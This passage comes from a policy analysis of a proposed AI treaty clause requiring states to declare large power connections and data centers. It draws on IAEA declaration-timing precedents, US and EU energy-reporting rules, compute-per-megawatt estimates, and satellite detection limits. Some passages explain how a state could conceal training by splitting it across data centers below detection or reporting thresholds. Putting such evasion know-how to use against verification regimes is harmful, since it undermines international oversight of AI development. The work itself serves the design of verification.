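A developer has usually put a lot of money at risk by the time it signs an agreement. The Hawesville contract lasts at least 15 years and requires security worth twice the highest expected monthly bill. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, which implies annual bills of around $230 million and so security of nearly $40 million or more. Some projects will still collapse after signing, but the state can cancel the entry and explain why.

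The duty to declare should begin when the agreement is signed, without waiting for a regulator's approval. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026) records that the utilities filed the Hawesville agreement on 14 April and that the commission approved it on 21 August. Waiting for approval would have given the treaty body five months' less warning.

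Energization proves that a site is real, but a declaration made then would be too late for most other purposes. If the 370 MW of computing equipment at Hawesville were all H100 servers, it would include about 285,000 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, a common allowance for large training runs, these chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about two and a half hours. They could reach 10^27 operations, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in only about 100 days.

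Yearly reporting alone would be slower still. The Additional Protocol's May updates cover the previous calendar year, so a site that opened in January 2027 could go undeclared until May 2028, long enough for four of those 100-day runs. The clause combines the earlier deadline with a yearly update, which is still useful for correcting old entries.

> 4. A Party shall submit an entry within 30 days of the earliest of these events: the signing of a connection or supply agreement, a government decision to build the site or authorize its construction, or the issue of a permit for its on-site generation. It shall report energization within 30 days, and shall confirm or correct every entry by 15 May each year.

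The government decision is on the list because a military data center might never have a commercial contract. Existing sites would go into an initial inventory, with a deadline like the Protocol's 180 days or the MIRI draft's 120.

### Code 3.1 and the cost of a late deadline

The wording about a government decision comes from an IAEA rule called Code 3.1, which determines when a state must send the agency the design of a new nuclear facility. The rule is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document attached to each state's safeguards agreement. The 1976 version normally required the design at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material, so a government could legally build most of a plant before telling the IAEA. The IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards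 Obligations at Qom*. Under the modified version, a state must report when it decides to build a facility or authorizes its construction, whichever comes first, and send more detail as the design develops.

A rule that required states to declare a data center shortly before its chips arrived would have the same flaw as the 1976 version. Chips are among the last things installed, after the owner has finished the substation, the cooling system and the halls.

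Iran accepted the modified version in 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the change, which its parliament had not ratified, and would go back to the 180-day rule. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) records the IAEA's reply that one side could not change the arrangements alone and that the safeguards agreement contained no way to suspend them. Iran also refused inspectors access to a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that the reactor was far from receiving nuclear material. The IAEA answered that its right to check a design did not depend on how complete the plant was.

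The disagreement became much more serious in September 2009, when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. By Iran's account, construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and the plant would operate in 2011. On those dates, Iran was about two years late under the modified rule but not late under the old one. In October, inspectors found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. None had been installed, but transformers and water chillers were already in a separate building. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes satellite images that showed construction in 2002–2004 and again from 2006. The agency said the late notice had reduced its confidence that Iran was not building other undeclared facilities. In November, a Board resolution expressed "serious concern" about the delay (IAEA, 2009).

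Iran said it wanted a reserve plant because other countries were threatening to bomb its main one at Natanz. Governments could object to listing data centers early for the same reason, since coordinates that help inspectors would also help an air force. This is a serious objection, but a deadline just before opening would not remove it and would only shorten the time the treaty body knew about the site.

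Iran again stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. As a result, the agency received no early designs for the new reactors Iran had publicly announced, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran now does not apply the modified rule, so most governments evidently find early notice tolerable.

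The latest dispute concerns an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel's bombing campaign began that morning and the inspection did not take place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November 2026 saying that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause therefore requires coordinates in the first submission.

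Syria broke the rule by never declaring a facility. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria said it had been a non-nuclear military site and that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found buried high-voltage equipment and transformers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) judged that the electrical equipment could have been sufficient for a reactor. The agency concluded from this, the building's layout and its cooling pipes that the building was very likely a reactor, which Syria should have declared under Code 3.1.

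The Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, in an IAEA resolution of the same title (2011). According to the agency's information, the reactor was not yet operating and had received no nuclear material. Under a 180-day rule, Syria might have argued that it had nothing to report yet. The earlier deadline removed that defense, but it did not help the agency find the site. The agency learned about the site from others after the bombing.

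Proof came only after a change of government. Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that the new authorities had supplied the missing design information and shown inspectors a store of nuclear material. The IAEA counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods.

Iran's legal argument relied on the deadline being in a secondary document that its parliament had not approved. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by putting the reporting deadline in its main text, along with the right to visit a site during construction.

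### Old connections with new users

Deadlines for declaring new projects do not help much when the connection already exists. The Hawesville smelter closed in 2022, but its power lines stayed in place. TeraWulf quotes Big Rivers as saying that the data center on the site will use about 482 MW of the transmission capacity that once served the smelter.

TeraWulf announced the Hawesville purchase in February 2026, along with the purchase of a second old industrial site, the Morgantown Generating Station in Maryland. The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds 1.5 GW to AI Power Portfolio* (2026) gives about 480 MW of existing power for Hawesville and 1.5 gigawatts of potential capacity for the two sites together, which implies roughly 1,000 MW for Morgantown. A power station's grid connection is designed to send electricity out, so a list of large users might not include Morgantown. Paragraph 1 exempts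 power stations only while they do nothing except supply the grid, so Morgantown would lose the exemption if it became a data center.

Other sites may change hands more than once. Alcoa closed its Massena East aluminum smelter in New York State in 2014, but the site still has a grid connection, according to Aluminum Market Update. Its last two production lines could make 84,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. Smelters typically use 14 to 15 MWh per tonne, so those lines would have drawn about 140 MW around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reported in April 2026 that Alcoa was close to selling the site to NYDIG, a bitcoin mining firm, and had been trying to sell ten former American smelter sites. If the sale went through and NYDIG later moved into AI, the same connection would have served smelting, bitcoin mining and AI.

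Hawesville would be fairly easy to catch, because TeraWulf signed a new electricity contract and a public regulator reviewed it. A bitcoin mine that switched to AI could leave no such record. The owner, the contract and the number of megawatts could all stay the same, and both uses run day and night, so even the meter might show little change. The operator would have to replace the machines, because bitcoin mining chips perform one narrow calculation and cannot train AI models. A change-of-use rule can refer to that replacement directly:

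> 5. A Party shall submit a new entry within 30 days if a declared site changes its main use, owner or end user, restarts after a year or more of disuse, or installs AI computing equipment that can draw more than a tenth of its total capacity. A closed site shall remain on the list until its owner gives up the connection capacity.

Under this paragraph, Hawesville would have stayed on the list as a closed smelter from 2022. The United States would have submitted new entries when TeraWulf bought the site and when Anthropic became the end user. A converted mine would need a new entry when the AI servers went in, even if nobody signed anything with the utility.

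When a state's yearly update does not mention an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry is still valid. If a treaty copied this practice, a government could let an outdated entry stand for years and later call it an oversight. The yearly confirmation in paragraph 4 should therefore cover each site individually, with a new statement from the owner about what the site does and who runs it.

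## National rules that already make large electricity users report

A government can declare only the sites it knows about. Under the illustrative clause, it would declare each large site's capacity, owner, use and generators. The easiest source for a national authority would be the reports that companies already file. The European Union and the United States both have such reporting rules, some in force and others only proposed. Their drafters wanted to save energy, compile statistics or keep the grid stable, and chose thresholds for those purposes, ranging from 300 kilowatts (kW) to 75 MW.

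| Rule | Threshold | Who reports, and to whom | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center database | 500 kW of computing equipment | Operators, to the EU or a national platform | Energy efficiency | In force |
| German register | 300 kW of connected load | Operators, to a federal register | Energy efficiency | Law since 2023 |
| Form EIA-872, a US federal survey | 1 MW of computing equipment | Operators, to the energy statistics agency | National statistics | Proposed, first survey planned for 2027 |
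| S.5054 and S.4213, US Senate bills | 25 MW | Operators, to government | Disclosure of energy and water use | In committee |
| Standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability body | 50 MW, at 100 kilovolts or more | Owners and operators, to NERC | Grid stability | Awaiting federal approval |
| Registry of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US | 50 MW | Utilities, to the registry | Grid planning | Approved |
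| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Developers, to their utility | Weeding out speculative requests | Law since 2025 |

### The European database

The EU has the broadest rule in force. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, anyone who runs a data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, enough for nearly 400 H100s, must report on it every year. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data center association EUDCA, lists energy, computing equipment and data traffic among the topics the reports must cover. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May. Operators report to a central European database, or to a national platform if their government requires it. The public can see only part of the data. The directive leaves fines to national governments. It also exempts data centers that serve only defense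 or civil protection, an exemption that would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

About 770 data centers reported in the first round, according to *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, an International Institute of Refrigeration article on the European Commission's analysis. They made up roughly 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000, so nearly 1,400 were missing from the data. The estimate is rough because nobody has a complete list of European data centers.

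Governments caused much of the failure. At the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, 21 countries had not passed the national laws that the reporting system needed (Dietrich, 2025, *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*). Three had not appointed the representative who starts the process, so their operators could not report. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* adds that some member states submitted nothing and that many operators lacked accurate figures.

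Operators that did report often left out their energy use, the most useful figure. In the Netherlands, 27% of the reporting facilities omitted it, according to the Uptime Institute (2025), a research and advisory firm for the data center industry. Those facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the ones that included it. A treaty body would have known that these sites existed, but it would have had the least information about the biggest ones. The number of Dutch data centers that reported was also well below three outside estimates of the total, which ranged from 184 to 289.

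The second round of reporting, which covered 2024, was not much better. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes continuing doubts about the data and says confidentiality concerns compromised the reporting. Even governments with no wish to hide anything have struggled to produce a complete list, so a treaty body could not assume that a European site missing from the list was secret.

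Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes further than the directive. It set the threshold at 300 kW and created a federal register, which passes operators' reports on to the European database. The threshold is based on the site's rated electrical connection, excluding backup feeds, so it is closer to connection capacity than the EU's measure of installed equipment. As passed, the act allowed fines of up to €100,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a large AI site, though it might worry the owner of a small server hall.

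### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

The United States has no comparable database, and its first attempt to make computing sites report their electricity use failed in early 2024. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to answer a survey, using an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. The survey covered 82 bitcoin mining companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024).

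One of them, Riot Platforms, sued on 22 February with an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) quotes their complaint about "sloppy government process, contrived and self-inflicted urgency, and invasive government data collection". The plaintiffs also accused the agency of giving in to political pressure. A federal judge delayed the survey, and the two sides settled on 1 March. Utility Dive (2024) reported that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received. To collect the data, EIA would have to publish a new notice and give the public 60 days to comment.

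The case ended before any court decided whether EIA could demand the information, but the agency's legal power to do so looks strong. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper in favor of federal reporting, traces that power to the energy shortages of the 1970s. A 1974 law requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the agency the data it requests. The miners won because EIA had rushed, and a government facing a treaty deadline would be tempted to do the same.

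### What followed for data centers

EIA has moved much more slowly with data centers. On 25 March 2026 it began voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and asked each to report on at least one data center, so a company with several could choose which to describe (EIA 2026).

On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged EIA to make data centers and other large users report every year. In a letter published by Warren's Senate office (2026), they asked for hourly, annual and peak consumption, and for the energy that AI servers use compared with ordinary cloud computing. They also wanted EIA to publish the results, and asked whether the survey would include data centers that generate their own power.

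EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that the pilots did include questions about on-site generation, and that they had to be voluntary because of the type of federal clearance the agency was using. It said it would run a second set in at least three more states by the end of September and then develop a mandatory national survey. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2026) noted that the pilots covered only a fraction of American data centers.

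Companies often ignore surveys of this kind. Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that less than a third of data center companies replied when a Texas state agency asked how much water they used. This rate is close to the response rate in Europe, where the law requires an answer.

EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. It would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 replies a year, each taking about nine hours, at a total cost of $1.16 million. That is roughly $830 per reply, so the cost of the paperwork is not a serious objection to the survey. But the notice does not list the questions or say whether companies must answer them. The comment period runs until 26 January 2027,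 and the first survey would follow later that year.

By then, ten months after the pilots began, EIA will still not have been able to require any answers. A treaty that gave states 120 or 180 days to list their existing sites would leave no time for this process. The United States would need a law authorizing its national authority to collect the data directly, preferably before the treaty entered into force.

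Utilities may soon report on data centers as well. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reported that Congress passed an affordability and jobs bill on 1 December that directs EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities already use to report their annual electricity sales. If both changes take effect, EIA will receive data on computing loads from both the companies that supply the power and those that use it.

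### Rules made for the grid

Grid operators already need information about large users so they can build enough capacity for new sites and keep the network stable once those sites are running. In October 2025 the US Secretary of Energy directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to consider reforming how large loads connect to the grid. The proposal generally defined large loads as those above 20 MW, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*.

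In June 2026 FERC issued separate orders in the proceeding to the regional grid operators, rather than a single national rule. Each operator must reform its procedures or explain why it should not have to. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the orders give explicit guidance on what FERC expects but do not impose one national tariff. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, defended separate orders as legally durable and suited to each region, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

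The operators filed their plans on 16 November. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study requests from large users and power plants in a single one-year review. A national authority that wanted a list of sites above 20 MW would still have to assemble it from many regional and local records.

PJM's registry comes closest to the list a treaty would require. PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. According to 商傳媒, FERC has approved a rule requiring utilities to report every user of 50 MW or more to the registry. Because the utility does the reporting, a site's owner cannot stay off the list simply by not filing a form. The registry would also include smelters and steelworks of that size.

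MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed to call any user above 50 MW a "large load", and to call it a "computational load" as well if at least 25 MW of its demand comes from computing equipment. Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, explains that this would let MISO apply some requirements only to data centers. A treaty body could use the same division to decide which entries to examine first.

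### NERC's moving threshold

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes grid standards that FERC can enforce. Large data centers may all switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register computing companies for the first time. The draft covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts if at least 1 MW of the load was computing, according to a presentation by Brinckman (2026) of the utility CenterPoint Energy. A factory with a server room could have met these criteria.

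In July FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file its standards. Companies from the power industry vote on NERC's rules, and NERC's August announcement (NERC, 2026) allowed each corporate group one vote in each segment of the industry. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the threshold had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV by the final ballot in October. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman's timeline puts approval in early 2027.

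The threshold therefore more than doubled in about six months. That may do little harm to grid stability, since the biggest sites cause the biggest disturbances. In a treaty, the same change would remove every site between 20 and 50 MW from the list. The voltage condition would also exclude a 60 MW data center on a 69 kV line from the standards. A treaty clause would work better if it set its threshold in megawatts alone.

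NERC's rules would carry stronger penalties than any of the surveys. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, another law firm's note, warned data center companies of a substantial risk of FERC enforcement. Fines under the Federal Power Act can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Texas relies instead on developers' need for their utility's cooperation to get power. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law against phantom loads, applies to new connections of 75 MW or more, although the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Developers give the information to their utility when they apply, and the law protects commercially sensitive details. Operators of sites that are already connected have much less to lose by withholding it.

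### The Senate bills

Two bills in the US Senate would require reports from data centers of 25 MW or more. S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would deny AI data centers a tax break and make operators disclose their electricity and water use. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it on 21 July, and it went to the Finance Committee. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, operators would report publicly on energy, water and backup power, though the summary wrongly describes the tax change as a benefit.

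S.4213, which Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois introduced in March, is more specific about energy. The bill sets its threshold by peak demand and requires reports of monthly energy use, the method of any on-site generation, and projections for at least five years (Congressional Record, 2026). The projections would be especially useful to a treaty body, which could compare them with the ramp schedule in a site's declaration. Negligent violations of the federal reporting requirements would cost $20,000 a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4213*. That comes to $7.3 million a year, about 3% of the Hawesville data center's expected electricity bill.

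Neither bill has left committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### What the reports leave out

None of the requirements published under these rules covers the number and model of AI chips at a site. S.5054 comes nearest. By PolicyRisk's account, it defines an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor, the type of chip used for most AI work, and devotes at least 20% of its capacity to AI. Because a single processor meets the first condition, the definition indicates almost nothing about how much computing a site can do. The EU collects data on computing equipment and EIA's pilots collect data on servers, but mainly to measure energy efficiency. If EIA includes the senators' question about AI servers, the answers would be more helpful.

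NERC's April draft defined computational load as demand from "information technology equipment, such as servers, storage, and networking hardware" (NERC, 2026). The rules are meant to cover cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers, so a mine that switched to AI could keep the same registration. The change-of-use report in the illustrative clause would therefore be a new duty even for companies that already report under all of these rules.

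Registration could also leave the tenant unidentified. The April draft would have registered "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users", so TeraWulf could have registered as the host at Hawesville without naming Anthropic. In August, NERC replaced this single category with separate registrations for owners and operators (NERC, 2026), which may help identify the tenant where it counts as the operator.

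The existing lists would be hard to merge because they measure different things. The EU and EIA thresholds count computing equipment, while Texas counts the whole load. Hawesville would appear as 370 MW on one list and 482 MW on another. The national authority would often have to ask companies again for the total capacity that the illustrative clause requires.

The United States might not be able to use some of the data. EIA plans to publish the results of its new survey only as totals, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law generally restricts identifiable answers to statistical purposes, so EIA could have a record of 1,400 data centers but be unable to give the national authority their names. The law does not cover connection agreements or grid operators' registries, although other confidentiality rules may. These records identify individual sites, and companies cannot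 get power without them, so they are a better starting point for treaty declarations than the surveys.

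## Choosing the threshold

Countries set their existing thresholds for purposes other than limiting AI, so a treaty would need its own. The choice depends on how much computing a connection below the threshold could power, and on how well inspectors could find a site that a state did not declare.

### From megawatts to training runs

Two formulas connect a site's power to the training it could do:

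> chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server
>
> training time = FLOP limit ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Using the same figures as before, a 10 MW site could run about 7,700 H100 chips at 1.3 kW each. With a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second per chip and 40% utilization (the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice), the chips would together perform about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest training limit in the published proposals, in 3.8 days.

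| Site power | H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 770 | 38 days | 1 year | 104 years |
| 10 MW | 7,700 | 3.8 days | 38 days | 10 years |
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 9 hours | 3.8 days | 1 year |

The table assumes that AI servers use all of a site's power, which is never quite true. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then another 20% for cooling and other needs at sites run by the biggest cloud companies, or 40% elsewhere. With these overheads, each H100 needs 1.8 to 2.1 kW, so a 10 MW site would hold only about 5,000 of them and take five or six days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

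The speed in the table is probably too low. It is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. The notes to the MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which together make each chip two and a half times as fast as in the table. With both corrections, the 10 MW site would need a little over two days. The thresholds under discussion differ by factors of ten, so errors of this size do not change the choice much.

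Sites also differ in how much computing they get from a megawatt. The largest known AI data center by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, where computing equipment uses 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's site in Abilene uses 824 MW but has more computing capacity, about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. A treaty body that ranked the two by power would put the site with less computing capacity first.

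Drafters can also derive the threshold from the training limit. If the parties want to ensure that no undeclared site could reach the limit within a year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP needs a threshold of about 100 MW. Each tenfold cut in the limit cuts the threshold tenfold, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP needs a threshold of about 1 MW, and 10^24 FLOP needs 0.1 MW. The United States has millions of commercial customers who use around 0.1 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so a power threshold could not support a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

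### More computing from the same megawatt

These conversions go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW of IT power (the power used by the computing equipment itself). Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2.7 times as much computing as it does now.

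The change is clearer building by building, because each one uses about 79 MW. The first opened in April 2024 with 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which probably opened at the end of June 2026, added 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fourth and a fifth in 2028, with about 300,000 and 400,000, though their plots were still empty in May 2026. If these projections are right, the fifth building will have about ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power.

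A tenfold increase in just over four years is about 1.7 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a similar long-run figure of 1.6 times a year for growth in chip performance per watt. If performance per watt keeps growing at 1.6 times a year, a site just under a fixed 10 MW threshold could hold 7,700 H100-equivalents today and about 80,000 in five years.

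A fixed threshold has advantages. Companies and national authorities would have to learn it only once, and no state could use a yearly revision to reopen the argument over its level. It might be good enough for a short-term agreement, or for one whose other parts would soon replace the threshold.

The parties could instead write a schedule of reductions into the treaty. To keep pace with chips whose performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the threshold would have to halve about every 18 months. Governments would know years ahead when they would need to collect more entries, and could hire staff in time. But the schedule would depend on a forecast. If performance per watt doubled every year instead, a site just under the threshold could hold twice the intended computing power after three years.

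A third design would fix the amount of computing and adjust the megawatt threshold to match. If the parties agreed on 10,000 H100-equivalents, the treaty body would calculate each year how much power the most efficient chips need to provide it. At the rates Epoch AI gives for Omaha, the threshold in IT power would have been 20 MW based on the building that opened in 2024 and 7 MW based on the one that opened in 2026. It would be 2 MW based on the last one in 2028.

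An index based on the best chips tracks the real concern best but gives the parties more to argue about. The speeds Nvidia normally advertises rely on a shortcut called sparsity and are double what most users get, so the treaty would have to say which speed counts. A state that can buy only older chips would also have to declare sites with much less computing power. And owners would not know whether they had to report until each yearly announcement.

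A schedule that the treaty body may speed up seems the best compromise. The MIRI draft similarly lets its agency lower the chip limit of 16 H100s if that proves too lax.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem than better chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A site would still take just as long to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the resulting model would be more capable. To compensate, the parties would have to lower the training limit and therefore the power threshold.

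Together the two trends would require the threshold to fall by a factor of almost five each year, from 10 MW to about 2 MW after one year and 0.4 MW after two. Both estimates date from 2024 or earlier, and Scher and Thiergart warned that algorithms could improve faster once AI systems did more of the research.

### Which sites inspectors could find

A state is more likely to report a site honestly if it thinks others would find the site anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which each search method stops working, which they call its breaking point. The table compares their ratings, which assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, with the judgments in the MIRI paper.

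| Cluster | Approximate power | MIRI authors | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | Easy to find | Work | Work |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 MW | Probably fairly easy | Work | Work in part |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW | Unclear | Fail | Work in part |
| 100 H100s | 0.13 MW | Quite difficult below this size | Fail | Fail |

Satellites fail to identify smaller data centers because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it has an array of cooling towers or large chillers. The array stands out on a building that small, because only 3% of commercial buildings in the United States under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With 1,000 chips, the owner can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a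 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The best direct evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

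Large sites can also be hard to spot. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. That is far higher than the 15% of leading chips covered by the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, but the database mostly covers the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI also warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing it has not found.

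Deliberate hiding makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They rate both satellite images and electricity records as only partly effective for finding a concealed site of 100,000 chips, and ineffective for finding smaller ones.

A government could also avoid building any large site. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a government that wanted to break the treaty could easily afford to split the work this way, even if doing so raised the cost by 30%. A threshold of 10 MW would miss all 20 sites unless the government applied the adding-up rule to itself.

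Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for data centers, although they would do both. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) likewise note that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project made up of small clusters.

These findings could support either a high or a low threshold. One view is that a treaty should require only what its members can check, as the 1963 test ban did by leaving out underground explosions. That would put the threshold at about 10 MW or higher. The other view is that declarations are most useful for connections that satellites miss, because the treaty body has no other regular source of information about them. Under a low threshold, an engineer who knew about an undeclared 5 MW cluster could report a clear violation without knowing what the chips were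 doing. The case for a low threshold is stronger if someone outside the government can see utilities' records of small connections. If the government controls those records, a low threshold adds paperwork but gives the government little more reason to be honest.

### How many ordinary sites would be on the list

The usual source for the number of large data centers, Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023), is out of date. It estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of 0.1 MW or more, including 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 110 to 225 above 100 MW. These are 70% confidence intervals. The public data behind them mainly described the United States and Europe, so the estimates probably missed some Chinese sites.

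There seems to be no newer world count by megawatts, but the number above 10 MW has clearly grown. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counted 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more on the way, but did not sort them by power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates the electricity use of 403 such sites. The median site uses 209 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, an average of 24 MW. If sites use 58% of their capacity, as the study's central case assumes, the median capacity is about 41 MW, and three quarters of the sites have more than 25 MW.

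If sites in other countries are similar, more than 1,000 of Synergy's 1,360 sites exceed 10 MW. The companies that run them hold only 48% of the world's data center capacity, so the worldwide total is probably well above the top of Pilz and Heim's range. The number above 100 MW is rising. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 campuses of that size announced since early 2021, though not all will open.

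Most of these sites are not mainly for AI. Epoch AI's database has 96 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts including cooling, an average of about 200 MW each. EIA had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States by 2024, some as large as 500 MW.

Industrial users are harder to count, but Germany has an unusually good record of them. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, administers a discount of up to 90% on network charges for customers who use more than 10 GWh a year (an average of 1.1 MW) at one connection and draw it steadily. In April 2026, 555 connections received the discount, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Industrienetzentgelte* (2026). Most of the customers make chemicals, metals, paper, glass or food, and some run data centers.

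The Bundesnetzagentur's earlier paper, *Entgelte für Industrie und Gewerbe* (2025), reports that more than 300 of the discounts go to sites on medium-voltage lines, which usually serve loads below about 20 MW. The transmission grid has about 60 large industrial connections, most of which receive the discount.

The German record is probably close to complete for steady loads, because companies have a strong reason to apply for the discount it records. The discount saves them about €1.42 billion a year in total, or €2.5 million per connection. The record leaves out large users whose demand varies, such as steelworks with electric arc furnaces. A declaration rule based on connection capacity would include them.

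The discount has also made German data centers harder to tell apart from factories. The regulator says many companies have spent years making their consumption as rigid as possible to qualify. An analyst looking for sites with a flat load would therefore find hundreds of factories. The regulator now wants to reward flexible consumption instead. If factories respond, a steady load will more clearly suggest a data center, but Germany will lose its list of sites with steady loads.

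Germany uses a little under 2% of the world's electricity. If other countries had as many steady loads per unit of electricity as Germany, the world would have around 30,000 above 1 MW. This estimate is rough because the mix of industries varies a lot between countries. But the list would probably be several times as long as that of the 5,502 facilities states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even without users whose demand varies.

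### Four thresholds compared

The next table combines the calculations and counts. The German figures above 1 MW are inferred from the voltage of each connection, because the regulator does not publish capacities.

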